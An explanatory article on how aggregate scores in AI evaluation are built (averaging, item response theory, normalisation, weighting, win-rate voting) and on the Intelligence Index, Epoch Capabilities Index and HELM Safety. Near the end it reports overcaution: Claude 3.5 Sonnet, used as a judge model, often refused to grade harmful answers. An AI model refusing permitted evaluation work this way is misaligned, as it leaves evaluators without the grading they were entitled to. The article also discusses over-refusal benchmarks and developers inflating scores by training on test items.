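# Aggregate scores in AI evaluation and whether component risks can be recovered from them

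## What an aggregate score is and what it means to recover its parts

An aggregate score is one number that an evaluator computes from several measurements of an AI model. Most of these models are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer written requests. Evaluators measure, for example, how often a model solves math problems, writes working code, or refuses to help build a weapon. Testing forty models on twelve tests produces a table of 480 numbers. An aggregate score reduces each model's row to one number, so that readers can rank the models.

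Working back from the single figure to the model's score on one of the dozen tests is harder. Whether a reader can do it depends on what else they have: the formula behind the figure, the scores of many other models, or the model's answers to the individual test questions.

### From one answer to one number

An item is a single test question or scenario. The evaluator gives it to the model and grades the response. Some grading is mechanical. On the multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the software counts the option letter the model rates most probable as its answer, so a model can never leave a question blank. Open-ended items allow many acceptable answers, and the grader is often a judge model, a second language model that marks the answer against a written rubric. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of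 nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking such automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

Tests differ in what counts as a pass. On a mathematics test, a model passes an item by giving the right answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses eight safety benchmarks, and on those made up of harmful requests, a model generally passes an item by refusing. One of the eight benchmarks measures over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, so a model passes its items by answering.

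*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as a set of items together with a metric, the rule that turns graded answers into a score. The metric is usually a plain average, so a model that passes 140 of 200 items scores 70%. When an evaluator combines several benchmark scores into an aggregate score, each benchmark score becomes a component of the aggregate. A model's profile is the full list of its component scores.

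An aggregate score can be the result of several rounds of averaging. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes three in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Two judge models mark each answer on a five-point rubric, and the mean of their marks is the item's score. The mean of the item scores is the benchmark's score. The overall score is the mean of the five benchmark scores after normalisation, which puts scores in different units on a common scale.

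Each of these steps discards information about how the score was made up. Two judges who both give half marks produce the same item score as one who gives full marks and one who gives zero. A benchmark score of 70% doesn't show which items the model failed. Averaging over items also sets weights (the numbers by which an evaluator multiplies components before adding them up) without anyone having to choose them. HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, has prompts on seven subjects. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 concern copyright and 25 concern harassment, so copyright counts four times as much as harassment in the HarmBench score. What counts as a component depends on which score is being broken down, since HarmBench is a component of the HELM Safety mean but has components of its own, such as copyright and harassment.

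### Two models with the same total

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on three hazards, meaning kinds of harm that a model might help someone cause. Each model gets a score from 0 to 100 on each hazard, where higher is safer, and its aggregate score is the unweighted average of the three.

| | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Biological weapons | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
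| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the scores are pass rates, model B refuses seven in ten harmful requests on every subject. Model A refuses nine in ten about cyberattacks or fraud, but only three in ten about biological weapons. The average gives both models the same score, while a formula that reported only the worst component would distinguish them.

### Who reads the number, and for what

Whether that tie matters depends on what the reader wants to do, and many readers just want to choose a model for a job. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, product owners and policymakers. The interviewees struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own use of a model. They also said that raw scores would push them towards the highest-scoring model, even where another would do the job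 about as well and fit the city's values better.

Computer scientists may be warier. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight researchers and found deep distrust of leaderboard rankings but continued use of them as rough aids. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. The team recruited this small sample largely through one university, and five of the eight had known little or nothing about such leaderboards beforehand.

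Procurement is a more formal version of the same choice. In *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, an article on draft guidance from the US standards institute, Smith (2026) writes that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to inform buying and deployment decisions, especially when they are short of time or money. The US government's purchasing agency has since brought in the same institute to help it select and interpret benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. For banks and insurers, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes screening candidate models by their scores in separate business domains. A model that scores well on IT management but poorly on regulation and compliance would get extra compliance testing before anyone signs a contract.

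Other readers follow trends rather than any particular model. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses benchmark results to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. It relies partly on "anchor" benchmarks, which must have scores from at least ten models on each side of 1 July 2024 so that older and newer models have a test in common.

An overall ranking may be all a reader needs to plot a trend line or cut forty candidates to five. Stewart and colleagues accept that a score built from separate behaviours can still rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. They object to inferring from a model's higher rank that it is safer on a particular behaviour. The example of models A and B shows why that inference fails.

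Release decisions usually need that further step. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, a signatory sets acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it identifies. It releases the model only if it finds each of those risks and the overall risk acceptable, so the overall judgement cannot replace the separate ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar structure. In deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, the company reviews separate risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, although it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. A company deciding whether to release model A on these terms would need to know the 30, and the 70 would not help.

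### Three senses of recovery

Suppose someone has the 70 and wants to recover the 30. "Recover" can mean three different things, and for the same model, the 30 may be impossible to recover in one sense, roughly recoverable in another, and recoverable in the third.

Exact recovery means working out the component scores from the aggregate score and the formula alone. This is impossible for model A, because the reader knows only that three numbers between 0 and 100 add up to 210. The profile 90, 90, 30 fits, as do 70, 70, 70 and many others, and no method or amount of computing power can determine which is correct from the total alone.

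Statistical recovery means predicting component scores from other scores, using patterns across many models. Suppose an analyst has the full profiles of a hundred earlier models, and in nearly all of them the three hazard scores lie within five points of one another. If a new model has an aggregate score of 70, the analyst predicts about 70 on each hazard. That prediction is right for model B but 40 points too high for model A on biological weapons. The method can have a small average error over all models and still be badly wrong about an unusual one, which is often the model a safety evaluator most wants to catch. The analyst can also predict from scores other than the total, as long as they tend to move with the missing one.

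Re-analysis goes back to the item-level answers. If the evaluator has published each item and model A's grade on it, anyone can sort the items by hazard, average them again and find the 30. This does not require models to resemble each other. It also allows groupings that the evaluator never reported, such as direct requests against requests inside a longer story. However, it does not correct grading errors, so if a judge model marked an answer wrongly, the error carries over into every new average that includes that answer.

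The main obstacle to re-analysis is getting the item-level answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, says that every benchmark run produces these answers but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the aggregates. It argues for publishing them by default and is accompanied by OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage is uneven, ranging from 11 to 252 models per dataset. Evaluators also have a decent reason to withhold data, since a model that has seen the questions during training may score higher than it would on fresh ones. NAAIMES lists keeping questions or answers private as a way to reduce that risk. When a benchmark is private, outsiders may be able to use only statistical prediction.

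### Latent factors and item response theory

Statistical recovery works only to the extent that scores move together, and researchers describe this shared movement with latent factors. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity, estimated from the scores, that would explain why several of them rise and fall together. Suppose that models with high scores in algebra also have high scores in geometry and physics, and that weak models are weak in all three. One explanation is that each model has some amount of a single quantity, and that each test score reflects this quantity plus something specific to the test. The calculation yields only numbers, and a name such as "general ability" or "caution" is the analyst's interpretation of them.

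If one factor accounts for nearly all the differences between models, one number per model nearly describes the whole profile, and statistical recovery works well. If many models are like A, which is strong on two hazards and weak on the third, one factor leaves a lot of the differences unexplained. The analyst then needs a second factor, on which A and B can differ widely even though their totals are the same.

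Item response theory (IRT) applies the same idea to single items. It comes from the testing of people, with the language model now in the place of the examinee. The two-parameter version, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, gives the chance that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. Ability belongs to the model, while the difficulty and the number a belong to the item. Difficulty is the ability at which the chance of passing is exactly 50%. The number a is the item's discrimination: how sharply the chance of passing changes with ability around that point. (The older Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.)

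For an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, and a model with ability 1.5, the formula gives sigmoid(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = sigmoid(2), or about 88%. The table compares this item with one that has the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5.

| Model's ability | Chance of passing, discrimination 2 | Chance of passing, discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
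| 1.5 | 88% | 62% |

A pass on the sharper item is much better evidence that a model is strong, because the strongest and weakest models in the table differ by 76 percentage points on that item and by 24 on the other.

Software estimates these numbers from a large table of which models passed which items. Ability has no natural unit, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes 1.5 a high value. Unlike raw pass rates, their estimates stay on one scale even when two models have answered different items. On a safety benchmark, "ability" is the tendency to give the answer that earns the point, which for harmful requests usually means refusing.

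The formula allows each model only one ability, so two models with equal ability must have equal chances on every item, which cannot be true of A and B. A fit that gave them equal ability would overestimate A's chances on the biological weapons items, underestimate B's, or both. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) addresses this by also giving every model and item a position on a two-dimensional map, where a shorter distance between a model and an item raises the chance of a pass. Stewart and colleagues use the more common approach, multidimensional IRT, which gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. The formula adds up the contributions before applying the sigmoid.

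## Rules for combining components and what each rule hides

The plain average that gave models A and B the same 70 is one of several rules an evaluator could use. Before applying any of them, the evaluator has to choose the components, put them on one scale and weight them. Most of the older writing on these choices is about ranking countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a count of more than 160 aggregate scores for countries and explains step by step how to construct such scores.

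The World Bank economist Martin Ravallion is warier of such scores. His *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012) uses "mashup index" for an aggregate score whose producer can choose the components and weights almost freely, limited mainly by the available data. National income also adds up unlike things, but it weights them by market prices, and economic theory explains when those prices are the right weights. A percentage point of refused fraud requests has no market price, so an aggregate safety score is a mashup index in this sense.

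### Choosing the components

A hazard that nobody measures gets a weight of zero. If the evaluator leaves biological weapons out of the profiles of A and B, A's average rises from 70 to 90 and B's stays at 70. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell that anything is missing. The OECD handbook warns that ignoring hard-to-measure dimensions can lead to bad policy.

Splitting a component also changes the total. If the evaluator replaces the single cyberattack score with separate scores for phishing, malware and network intrusion, and A gets 90 on each while B gets 70, three of the five components in the average are now about cyberattacks, and A leads by 78 to 70. Cyberattacks have more weight only because they have more components, just as the number of copyright items in HarmBench sets their weight.

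Some researchers have tried to select benchmarks more systematically. *Metritocracy* (2025) uses the theory of electing committees to pick a small set of benchmarks from a larger one. If a large enough group of the original benchmarks ranks a model near the top, the smaller set should reflect that high ranking.

### Putting the components on one scale

Components may be percentages, response times, costs or ratings, so they usually need normalisation before they can be added. The table lists four of the normalisation methods in the OECD handbook.

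| Method | Calculation | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Replace each score with its place in the order | How far apart the models are |
| Standardisation (z-scores) | Subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation | Whether the average model is good or bad |
| Min-max | Subtract the lowest score, divide by the range | The absolute level |
| Bands | Give fixed points for being in, say, the top 5% | All differences within a band |

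Min-max scaling uses the best and worst models' scores to set the scale for all the others, so adding one model can change how the rest rank. Suppose scores range from 20 to 90 on a mathematics test but only from 94 to 98 on a safety test. Model P scores 60 on mathematics and 98 on safety, and model Q scores 80 and 96. Rescaled to 0–100, P has 57 and 100, an average of 79, and Q has 86 and 50, an average of 68. If a new model then scores 54 on the safety test, the range of safety scores grows from 4 points to 44. Q's safety score rises from 50 to 95 and its average to 91, well ahead of P's 79, although neither model's answers have changed. Fixing the endpoints in advance prevents this, but someone then has to justify the endpoints.

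### Setting the weights

The weighted arithmetic mean is

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the components and the weights, the w's, add up to 1. With weights of 0.4 for cyberattacks, 0.4 for fraud and 0.2 for biological weapons, A beats B by 78 to 70. With 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A has 66 and B is ahead. B has 70 under any weights, because all its components are equal. A is ahead whenever biological weapons get less than a third of the weight and behind whenever they get more, so the tie comes from equal weighting and nothing else.

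Most country scores use equal weights. The OECD handbook notes that this is still a choice of weights, and that it can hide a lack of evidence for them. Alternatives include asking experts to divide 100 points among the components, deriving weights from correlations, and a "benefit of the doubt" method that gives each country the weights that maximize its score. The handbook tries five methods on the Technology Achievement Index, a UN measure with eight components, for 23 countries. Finland ranks first or joint first under all five, but Korea's rank ranges from second to sixth and Norway's from fifth to sixteenth.

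In an arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much of a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. An evaluator who gives cyberattacks a weight of 0.4 and biological weapons 0.2 treats one extra point on the first as making up for two lost points on the second, whether or not anyone would accept that trade if asked. Normalisation makes the trade harder to see, because the published weights apply to the rescaled scores. Ravallion complains that index producers rarely work out what their weights imply in the original units, such as dollars and years of life.

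Changing the weights in a score can change decisions substantially even when the two versions correlate at 0.95 or more, a result often cited as reassurance. Ravallion gives an example from the World Bank, which rates countries' policies and allocates cheap loans using a version of the score with extra weight on governance. Across countries, that version correlates at 0.96 with the equally weighted one. But the loan formula is very sensitive to the score, and Ravallion estimates that the extra weight raised the allocation by at least 20% for 16 of 77 countries and cut it by at least 20% for another 15. A release threshold for AI models could have a similar effect, since a small change in the total could move a model near the threshold across it.

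### Stated weight and actual influence

Even a weight that everybody has agreed on may not describe how much a component affects the ranking. A component on which all models score the same can't separate them, whatever its weight. One way to measure influence is to ask how much of the variation in totals comes from each component:

share of component i = wᵢ × covariance(xᵢ, total) / variance(total)

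If two components have equal weights and vary independently across models, with standard deviations of 20 points and 2 points, the variance of the total is 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 4 = 101. The first component contributes 100 of this, or about 99% of the variance, even though its stated weight is only half.

Standardisation gives the components equal spread, but it doesn't correct for correlation between them. Suppose three standardised components have equal weights, and two are perfectly correlated while the third is unrelated to both. The correlated pair then accounts for 80% of the variation in the total and the third for 20%. The OECD handbook calls this double counting. Reducing the weights of correlated components is one response, but the handbook cautions against doing so mechanically, because two components can correlate strongly and still measure different things. A model's resistance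 to fraud requests and its resistance to bioweapons requests might be such a pair.

Unequal difficulty causes a similar problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that if points are easier to gain on one task than another, an average rewards progress on the easier task more.

### Four means and a win rate

The table applies five rules to the two models, with equal weights throughout.

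| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 62 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ) | 54 | 70 |
| Minimum | the smallest x | 30 | 70 |
| Mean win rate | share of comparisons with other models that the model wins | 67% | 33% |

The first four rules differ in how much a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Under the arithmetic mean, a small gain for A on biological weapons raises the aggregate as much as an equal gain on cyberattacks. Under the geometric mean it raises the aggregate three times as much, because A's cyberattack score of 90 is three times its biological weapons score of 30, and under the harmonic mean it raises it nine times as much. Under the minimum, only gains on biological weapons raise the aggregate until A's score there catches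 up with the other two. For positive scores, the four results always rank in this order from highest to lowest, and they are equal only when all the components are equal.

Mean win rate reverses the ranking and puts A first, because A beats B on two of the three hazards. The margin of A's loss on biological weapons doesn't matter, so A's win rate would be the same if its score there were 69 or 0.

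A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so a model that scores zero on one component ties with a model that scores zero on all of them. The harmonic mean is undefined when any component is zero, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Neither mean works on z-scores, because about half of them are usually negative.

The direction of the scale also matters. If the evaluator reports failure rates instead of pass rates, A has 10, 10 and 70, B has 30 on everything, and lower is better. The arithmetic means are still tied at 30, but the geometric mean is now 19 for A and 30 for B, so A looks safer. This is because the geometric mean is most sensitive to the smallest numbers, which on a failure scale are A's strengths. It penalises weak spots only when higher scores are better.

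Reporting the minimum component score shows a model's weak spot, and Ravallion mentions a proposal to judge countries' development by their worst component. The minimum depends heavily on normalisation, since a 30 on biological weapons has to mean the same as a 30 on fraud. It is also sensitive to noise. If a model's true score is 70 on each of three hazards and each measurement has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 4 points, its lowest measured score will be about 67 on average. With ten hazards it will be about 64, so testing more hazards lowers the average reported score even when the model has no weak spot.

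### The Human Development Index changes its rule

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three after normalisation, so a country could make up for short lives with high income at a constant rate. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean. *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) explains that the change was meant to limit this substitution and reward balanced achievement. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) still use the geometric mean.

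Critics soon noticed a drawback of the change to a geometric mean, which is that improvements in health add very little to the total when income is close to zero. With three components, a small gain in one raises the total by roughly the gain × total / (3 × that component), and a near-zero income keeps the total low. Zimbabwe had the lowest HDI in 2010, at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ravallion calculated that its life expectancy would have to exceed 150 years for its score to match that of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Under the HDI's implicit trade-off, an extra year of life was worth about 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe scored 0.45 under an alternative formula that Ravallion preferred.

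In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, published by New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI), a member of the HDI team replied that people should judge the method by its principles, whether or not they like where it puts a region. DRI's rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), granted that the old formula's unlimited substitution between components had been dubious, but objected that changing the formula, with the same data, sharply lowered the scores of many sub-Saharan African countries.

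Both sides had the mathematics right, and which property counts as a defect depends on what the score is for. Someone tracking progress wants a real gain in life expectancy to show up in the total. Someone deciding whether to release model A may be content that further gains on fraud barely move the total while its score on biological weapons is 30. According to the OECD handbook, neither mean is suitable if no gain in one area can make up for a loss in another.

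### Benchmarks as voters

Mean win rate avoids the problem of units because it uses only the order of the models on each benchmark. This makes it a kind of voting, with benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates, so it has some of the well-known problems of elections.

Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five benchmarks, so X has a win rate of 0.6 and Y has 0.4. Now add model Z. From best to worst, the order is X, Y, Z on the three benchmarks that X won and Y, Z, X on the other two.

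| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Y is now in first place because it beats Z on all five benchmarks and X doesn't. X still beats Y on three of the five, and neither model has changed.

Reversals like this occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 23 language models on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It orders them by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of output, which gives the same order as mean win rate. In world history, adding a weak model, Llama-2, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had outranked. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

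Comparing models two at a time by majority vote removes this dependence on other models, but it may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule escapes all such trouble. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

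- it produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings;
- it puts one model above another whenever every task does;
- no single task always decides the outcome;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Mean win rate breaks the last condition. The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, which use more than rankings, so Zhang and Hardt tested both kinds of rule on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They measured diversity, meaning how much model rankings differ between tasks, and sensitivity, meaning how much the final ranking can shift under changes that should be irrelevant. For win rates, the change was adding other models. For averages, it was mixing random labels into some tasks. This shouldn't change the order of models on those tasks, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores and so reduces the tasks'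 influence on the average.

The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two useless extremes: a benchmark that repeats a single task, which is perfectly stable, and one whose tasks rank models at random. The researchers measured sensitivity by the largest shift they could find, so everyday changes will usually do less damage. Still, the finding that aggregate scores are more fragile when their components differ fits what Ravallion says about weights. If the components are perfectly correlated, the ranking is the same under any weights, but then there is no point in combining them.

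Arrow's first condition may be too demanding for benchmarks, though, because real tests don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns that make majority voting safe. In one pattern, the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Models ordered from small and fast to large and accurate might fit this pattern. It held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they checked, or about 41%. An evaluator can check for the pattern before choosing a rule.

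### The case for a plain average

The unweighted arithmetic mean has advantages, but *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that it assumes the tasks' metrics are all of the same kind, and proposes voting rules instead. The alternatives to the mean have drawbacks too.

Anyone with the components can check an average by hand, and A's 70 splits into contributions of 30, 30 and 10. If the scales are fixed, a model's average depends only on its own answers, so adding a model can't reorder the existing ones as Z did. Min-max scaling removes that advantage, as in the example of P and Q. Averaging also cancels some of the noise that the minimum picks up. Three independent errors of 4 points each leave an error of about 2.3 points in the mean.

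One argument for a plain average is that it is hard to tune, which is largely true for the evaluator. An evaluator who could pick the weights after seeing the results could rank either A or B first. Committing to equal weights removes that option, though the evaluator can still choose and group the components.

Mean win rate appears harder than the arithmetic mean for a developer to rig by training on benchmark tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each model, how many tasks its developer would have to include in the training data to take first place, assuming that training on a task is enough to come top on it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under mean win rate. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the medians were 16 and 44.5.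 This is probably because a large gain on one task can offset small deficits on many others under an average, while under a win rate the most a task can yield is a win over every rival on that task.

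## How published capability and safety scores are built

Most published scores for AI models are averages of some kind, so they differ mainly in which tests the evaluator includes, what counts as a pass, and how the evaluator converts different kinds of results to a common scale. Some evaluators print the component scores next to the total, while others publish them on a separate page or only in part.

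### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis tests language models and ranks them by its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, in use in late November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, with each category worth 25%. The last column of the table divides each evaluation's weight by its number of items, which gives the points, out of 100, that a model gains by reliably solving one more item.

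| Evaluation | Category | Items | Weight | Points per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 91 | 15% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
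| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Science | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 3,000 | 15% | 0.003 |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

Solving one more CritPt physics problem raises the aggregate score as much as answering 75 more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. This comparison counts only AA-Omniscience accuracy, which has 10% of the weight, and leaves out the other 5%, which rewards a low rate of made-up answers. As with the copyright items in HarmBench, this ratio could arise without anyone choosing it.

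Eight of the nine evaluations already give results between 0 and 100%. AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work, gives an Elo rating, the system that chess players use to turn wins and losses into numbers. Judge models compare two submissions for the same task and pick the one with the better analysis or the better presentation. Artificial Analysis also checks each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, converts those results into imaginary head-to-head matches, and combines all three into one rating. It normalises the rating with

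component = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The scale gives one version of GPT-5.5 a rating of 1000, which becomes 25%. An extra 100 Elo points raises the component by 5 percentage points and the total by 0.75, about the same as five more solved tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Because the endpoints of 500 and 2500 are fixed, a new model can't reorder the old ones as it could under min-max scaling, though Artificial Analysis may move them as models improve.

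Some evaluations don't let a model make up for a failure within a task, but aggregate scores let it make up for a weak result on one evaluation with a strong result on another. On GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long documents, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 per task. A model that met 12 of 13 on every task would score zero. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets nothing for a task if it breaks one of the task's rules, however much of the work it finished. FrontierCode has a similar rule for its most serious checks. Once each evaluation has its score, however, a model can offset any weakness in coding with general knowledge, in proportion to the weights the evaluations carry.

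Anyone with the component scores can recompute the Intelligence Index using its published weights. Most of these scores are on Artificial Analysis's separate leaderboards for individual evaluations. The AA-Briefcase rating is harder to find because the index uses the rating from the day a model was added, which may differ from the current one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Artificial Analysis runs the same nine evaluations on every model. This is impractical for comparing models released several years apart, because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI and collaborators at Google DeepMind, gets around this by combining existing results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Many of these models had never been run on the same tests.

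The formula is close to the item response formula, but it applies to whole benchmarks:

expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Capability takes the place of ability, and slope takes the place of discrimination.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 1, and three models.

| | Score on Easy | Score on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
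| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set Easy's difficulty to 0. Since sigmoid(−1) is 27% and sigmoid(2) is 88%, the old model has a capability of −1 and the middle model 2. The middle model scores 27% on Hard, so Hard is one unit above it, at 3. The new model scores 50% on Hard, so its capability is also 3, four units above the old model's, although the two models took no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for the new model on Easy and 2% for the old model on Hard.

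The comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If its developer had trained it on questions like those in Easy, and it would otherwise have scored 73%, its true capability would be 1. Hard would then have a difficulty of 2, and the new model a capability of 2. One inflated score would therefore have raised the capability estimate of another company's model by one unit. With dozens of linking models, errors like this partly cancel out. The software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together.

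Epoch AI now maintains the score as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. Some results come from developers, who may report only favorable ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The software fits all the results together, so a model's value can shift slightly when other models' results are added.

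Epoch AI sets the scale by stretching and shifting the fitted capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If those were the middle and new models in the example, one unit of fitted capability would equal 20 points, and the old model would get 70.

Epoch AI says that the absolute values of these scores mean nothing and that only comparisons between them are meaningful. Zero has no meaning on this scale, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. The scale also has no maximum. To make the values more concrete, Epoch AI plots a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score at each capability level. It plots the actual results as dots, so a reader can see how far models depart from the curve.

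A specialised model can have a low overall score and still be very good in its own field, so Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 155 overall and 160 in mathematics has the mathematics results expected of a model with 160 overall. To get a field score, a model must have between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, because near either end of the benchmark scale, models with very different capabilities would get nearly the same result. Many models with an overall score don't meet this condition in every field, so their profiles lack some field scores.

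### Why capability has no natural unit

Even if these scores rank models correctly, a gain of ten points may not always be the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes this objection to every current measure of AI capability. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A test that is only loosely related to an ability can still put people in the right order, but the differences between their scores reflect the differences in their ability only if the relationship is nearly exact.

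The distances in Epoch AI's score come from the shape of the sigmoid, which makes going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark count as two units. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data as well. The step from 88% to 98% is 95% as large as the step from 50% to 88% under the sigmoid, but only 75% as large under the cumulative bell curve, another common choice in item response theory.

Lewis considers that a minor problem, since the overall picture stays much the same. Epoch AI's scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If progress slowed but newer benchmarks measured ever smaller differences, scores might keep rising at the old pace. The fitting procedure can distinguish this from real progress only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only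 in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

How fast AI appears to progress depends on the scale used. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched its score, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in the score corresponded to exponential growth in time horizon. Lewis notes that if time horizon were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

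Epoch AI partly concedes this. It says that its scale is linear in theory, but that other things people care about may not change linearly with it. I think Lewis is right about distances, and his objection applies equally to the 75-to-1 exchange rate in the Intelligence Index. The objection matters little for rankings, though, which are what most readers of these scores want.

### HELM Safety

On the safety side, HELM Safety is one of the simplest scores. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, chose five existing benchmarks to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception:

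- HarmBench has requests for harmful help, such as misinformation or chemical weapons.
- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short requests that are plainly unsafe.
- BBQ has multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to rely on a social stereotype.
- Anthropic Red Team has prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.
- XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

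BBQ counts exact matches with the correct option. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judge the answers on the other four benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model at launch by this score, made a poor judge because it often refused to grade harmful answers, and in one test it graded only 73% of them.

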